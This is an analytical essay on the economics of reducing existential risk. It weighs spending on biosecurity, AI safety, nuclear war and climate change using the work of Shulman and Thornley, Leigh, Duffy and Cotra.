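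Shulman and Thornley then propose a set of measures that includes protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Discounting this at 7% a year, as if the whole benefit arrived at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive.

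The argument depends on the measures lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points, for which there is no direct evidence. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a very large number of worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. Under their conservative assumptions, the spending breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 points, about a thirtieth of the risk they start from. But if that starting risk is ten times smaller, the measures would have to remove about a third of it to break even.

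Combining the measures also makes it hard to tell whether biosecurity is worth its share of the cost. Biology accounts for about $300 billion of their roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, but engineered pandemics contribute only about a sixth of the risk. The whole package could pass the test because of cheap work on AI and nuclear weapons. They also assess the biological measures separately. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. The biological measures cost about $30 billion a year, so they narrowly pass without relying on a forecast of an unprecedented disaster.

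Most of the benefit would go to people outside the United States. If the measures reduce the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, they save an expected five million lives worldwide at $80,000 each. If the reduction is 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more likely, the cost is $16,000 per life. The American government could therefore justify the spending for its own citizens' sake, but a donor who cares equally about everyone would pay four to 20 times as much per life saved as they would by funding malaria medicine.

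Counting only present lives also changes which measures look best. A refuge might let a few thousand survivors rebuild civilisation, but it would save almost none of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should fund such projects to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the annual budget would be $1.65 billion.

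Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, used similar reasoning in his Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Economists usually measure social welfare by adding up people's wellbeing over time, with less weight on later years. Leigh adds a term that equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. Consumption recovers after a depression, but extinction sets the survival term to 0 and eliminates all later wellbeing.

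Leigh reports that the economist Charles Jones applied the value of a statistical life to the danger from AI. Some versions of Jones's model justify spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing that danger, and his baseline justifies more than 8%, without valuing future generations. Leigh finds this less surprising when he compares it with the roughly 4% of GDP that it made sense to spend on limiting deaths from COVID-19.

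He also explains why governments spend so little. Each country would rather leave the cost to others, companies profit more from new capabilities than from defences, and voters rarely reward a government for preventing a disaster. These are good reasons to think current spending is too low, but they don't show how much a particular programme would achieve.

Some of the lecture's evidence is weaker for biology than it sounds. Jones's percentages are for AI, and apply to biology only if the size of the risk and the effect of spending are similar. Leigh says that the case for reducing biological extinction risk remains substantial after steep discounting. This is true of the estimates based on the Oxford survey, but not of the other two models. He also makes the common mistake of presenting Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction.

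### What donors should pay

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum discussion of Jones's work, contains an objection to all of these calculations. If a life is worth $10 million but a health charity can save one for $5,000, a programme can pass the government's test without being a good use of a donation. This is right about donations, but it applies less to a government that would otherwise spend the money on safer roads at home.

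Laura Duffy made the comparison for donors in a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. She examined a "common-sense case" for reducing existential risk, which counts people living in the next 120 to 180 years equally and ignores everyone after them. Her model includes 12 hypothetical projects that cost $100 million each, with different chances of working and of making things worse. She compared them with the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets.

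In her model, a project is at least ten times as cost-effective as bed nets if it removes more than about 1.5 basis points (0.015 percentage points) of existential risk per billion dollars. The least effective of her projects removes about 0.2 basis points per billion and does slightly less good than bed nets.

The $250 billion programme falls far short of this. With biological risk at 2%, it removes two basis points of extinction risk, or 0.008 per billion dollars. Its effect on smaller pandemics would add to its value, but the common-sense case for preventing extinction needs projects that reduce risk at a much lower cost. Such projects may exist. According to 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie's team thinks its plan could at least halve the worst biological risks. Halving a 2% risk would remove 100 basis points, which would meet Duffy's mark at any cost up to about $67 billion. Nobody has tested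 whether the plan would reduce risk by that much.

Duffy also considered donors who especially dislike the possibility that their money will achieve nothing or do harm. If a project has a 45% chance of raising the risk when it has any effect, it soon becomes worse than doing nothing as this aversion grows. A project with a 90% chance of having an effect, and a 90% chance that the effect is good, remains worthwhile if the aversion is small. That favours protective equipment over, say, research that might help an attacker. The model assumes that every project does more good than harm on average and that returns don't diminish, so it may overstate the value of the projects a real donor could fund.

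### Biosecurity compared with work on AI

Additional resources can do more good against a smaller risk than a larger one. Ajeya Cotra (2025), in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, puts existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, but thinks that many people with general skills should move from AI to biosecurity. She considers biosecurity much more neglected and sees a lot of straightforward work to do in detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and sterilisation. She says people working on AI can find it hard to know whether their work helps at all.

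With AI risk at 25% and biological risk at 2%, taking one percentage point off AI risk raises humanity's chance of surviving both by 1.33%. Taking one point off biological risk raises it by 1.02%. A dollar spent on biosecurity therefore has to remove about 1.3 times as many points as a dollar spent on AI safety to do as much good. Halving biological risk would do about 30% as much good as cutting AI risk by a tenth, so it would be the better use of money if it cost less than about 30% as much.

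Diminishing returns complicate this. If each doubling of spending on a danger removes the same fraction of its original risk, the next dollar does more good where the danger is large and existing spending is small. On Cotra's midpoints, biosecurity is the better choice only if AI work already receives more than 16 times as much money, or if biological risk responds better to spending. On Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3.3% for biology, AI work would need to receive only about three times as much. By 2021 Open Philanthropy had given about twice as much to AI as to biosecurity, which would have favoured AI on either set of figures. Cotra's case therefore depends on spending having changed a great deal since then, or on biological risk being much easier to reduce.

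Total spending is a poor guide to how neglected the work is. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, but Shulman and Thornley think that much of it was unsuitable for the most extreme threats. Biosecurity measures also reduce risk by less when others are already in place. In their example, pathogen monitoring would remove 0.5 points of existential risk on its own, but only 0.25 if research had already been made safer.

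*Longtermists should work on AI* takes the opposite view from Cotra. It argues that no other cause has benefits and dangers as large as AI's, and that returns are so high that AI remains the best choice even after they diminish. Snyder-Beattie himself wrote in a 2021 comment on *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* that AI is "substantially more important than bio" if only the long-term future counts. This is compatible with Cotra's advice, since she agrees that AI is more important overall but disagrees about where an extra person can do the most.

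The forecaster Eli Lifland replies to Cotra that work on AI might make the future better as well as more likely to happen, and that comparing extinction or existential risks misses that benefit. Cotra answers that most of the people she has in mind are trying to prevent an AI takeover or misuse, so the comparison is fair for them.

Thorstad replied to Cotra that there is little evidence that biology poses an existential risk. Snyder-Beattie gave the example of mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, which he thinks would pose an existential risk if nobody prepared. If Thorstad is right and the risk is closer to the superforecasters' 0.01%, halving it would remove only 0.005 percentage points, and biosecurity would need to be extraordinarily cheap to compete with AI work as a way of preventing extinction. It could still be worth funding to prevent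 ordinary pandemics.

No experiment can show which of these views is right. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* rates randomised trials as impossible for this purpose, natural experiments as unlikely, and direct estimates of the reduction in risk as feasible "with effort". The comparison will still depend on people's judgements of how many points a project removes, and those judgements differ by much more than the 1.3 in the calculation above.

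### If AI is likely to kill everyone

A high risk of extinction from AI shrinks the long-run gain from biosecurity work, but it doesn't make the work pointless, though people sometimes conclude that it does. The gain is zero only if AI is certain to kill everyone. Even if AI has a 99% chance of killing everyone this century, and nothing threatens humanity afterwards, a programme that lowers biological risk by one percentage point has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving humanity for good.

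A pessimist who puts AI risk at 90% has a strong reason to look at AI first, since cutting that risk by one percentage point does nearly ten times as much good as cutting biological risk by one point. But some pessimists expect a catastrophe because they think nobody knows how to make AI safe. If they also think more money wouldn't help much, biosecurity might remove more than ten times as many points of risk per dollar as AI safety work, and would then be the better choice even for humanity's long-run survival.

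Biosecurity might also protect people from AI. Cotra thinks her 1–3% estimate probably leaves out cases where AI systems use pathogens to take over, and that defences against disease could help in those cases. If an AI system needed a pathogen in one in 20 of the pessimist's AI catastrophes, and better defences stopped half of those, AI risk would fall by 2.25 points. That is more than 20 times the 0.1-point fall in total risk from a programme that cuts biological risk by one point. The benefit depends on how often an AI system would need a pathogen, because it disappears if the system could use another method.

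The lives that biosecurity saves before any later catastrophe also count. If an AI catastrophe comes ten years after the pandemic, each person saved gains ten years instead of 50. At $2.5 million per life, the cost of a life-year rises from $50,000 to $250,000. The same catastrophe would also shorten the lives of children saved from malaria, who stand to lose even more years, so its possibility is no reason for a donor to move money from biosecurity to malaria.

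### Nuclear war and climate change

The case for prevention based on present lives is stronger for nuclear war than for engineered pandemics. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5% over a century, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at about 0.1%. If a full-scale war would kill five billion people, lowering its probability from 5% to 4.95% would save 2.5 million lives in expectation. If that reduction cost $250 billion, each life saved would cost $100,000, one twenty-fifth of the cost in the first pandemic example. The death toll is uncertain, and Shulman expects less severe famine than some researchers do, but he and Thornley still put expected deaths in the billions.

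Because much of this benefit comes from saving people alive today, it depends little on whether the dangerous period ends. For someone who wants to lower total extinction risk, the 0.1% alone is a weaker reason to choose nuclear work. Its effects on other dangers could matter more, because the survivors of a nuclear war might be less able to control pathogens or AI. But nuclear disarmament could also increase biological risk if a country replaced its nuclear deterrent with biological weapons.

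Most of climate change's effect on extinction risk is probably indirect. Shulman and Thornley think that the direct risk is small, but that warming could increase conflict between countries and push them towards dangerous technological solutions. The answer in the four situations is therefore different. If the danger never ends, cutting emissions helps for a long time. If it ends within 20 years, most of the benefit comes too late to affect extinction risk, though cutting emissions would still spare people heat, floods and failed harvests. Some climate measures cost more than any one country would gain but less than a group of countries would gain together, so agreements to share the cost matter more than for pandemic defences that a country can justify alone.
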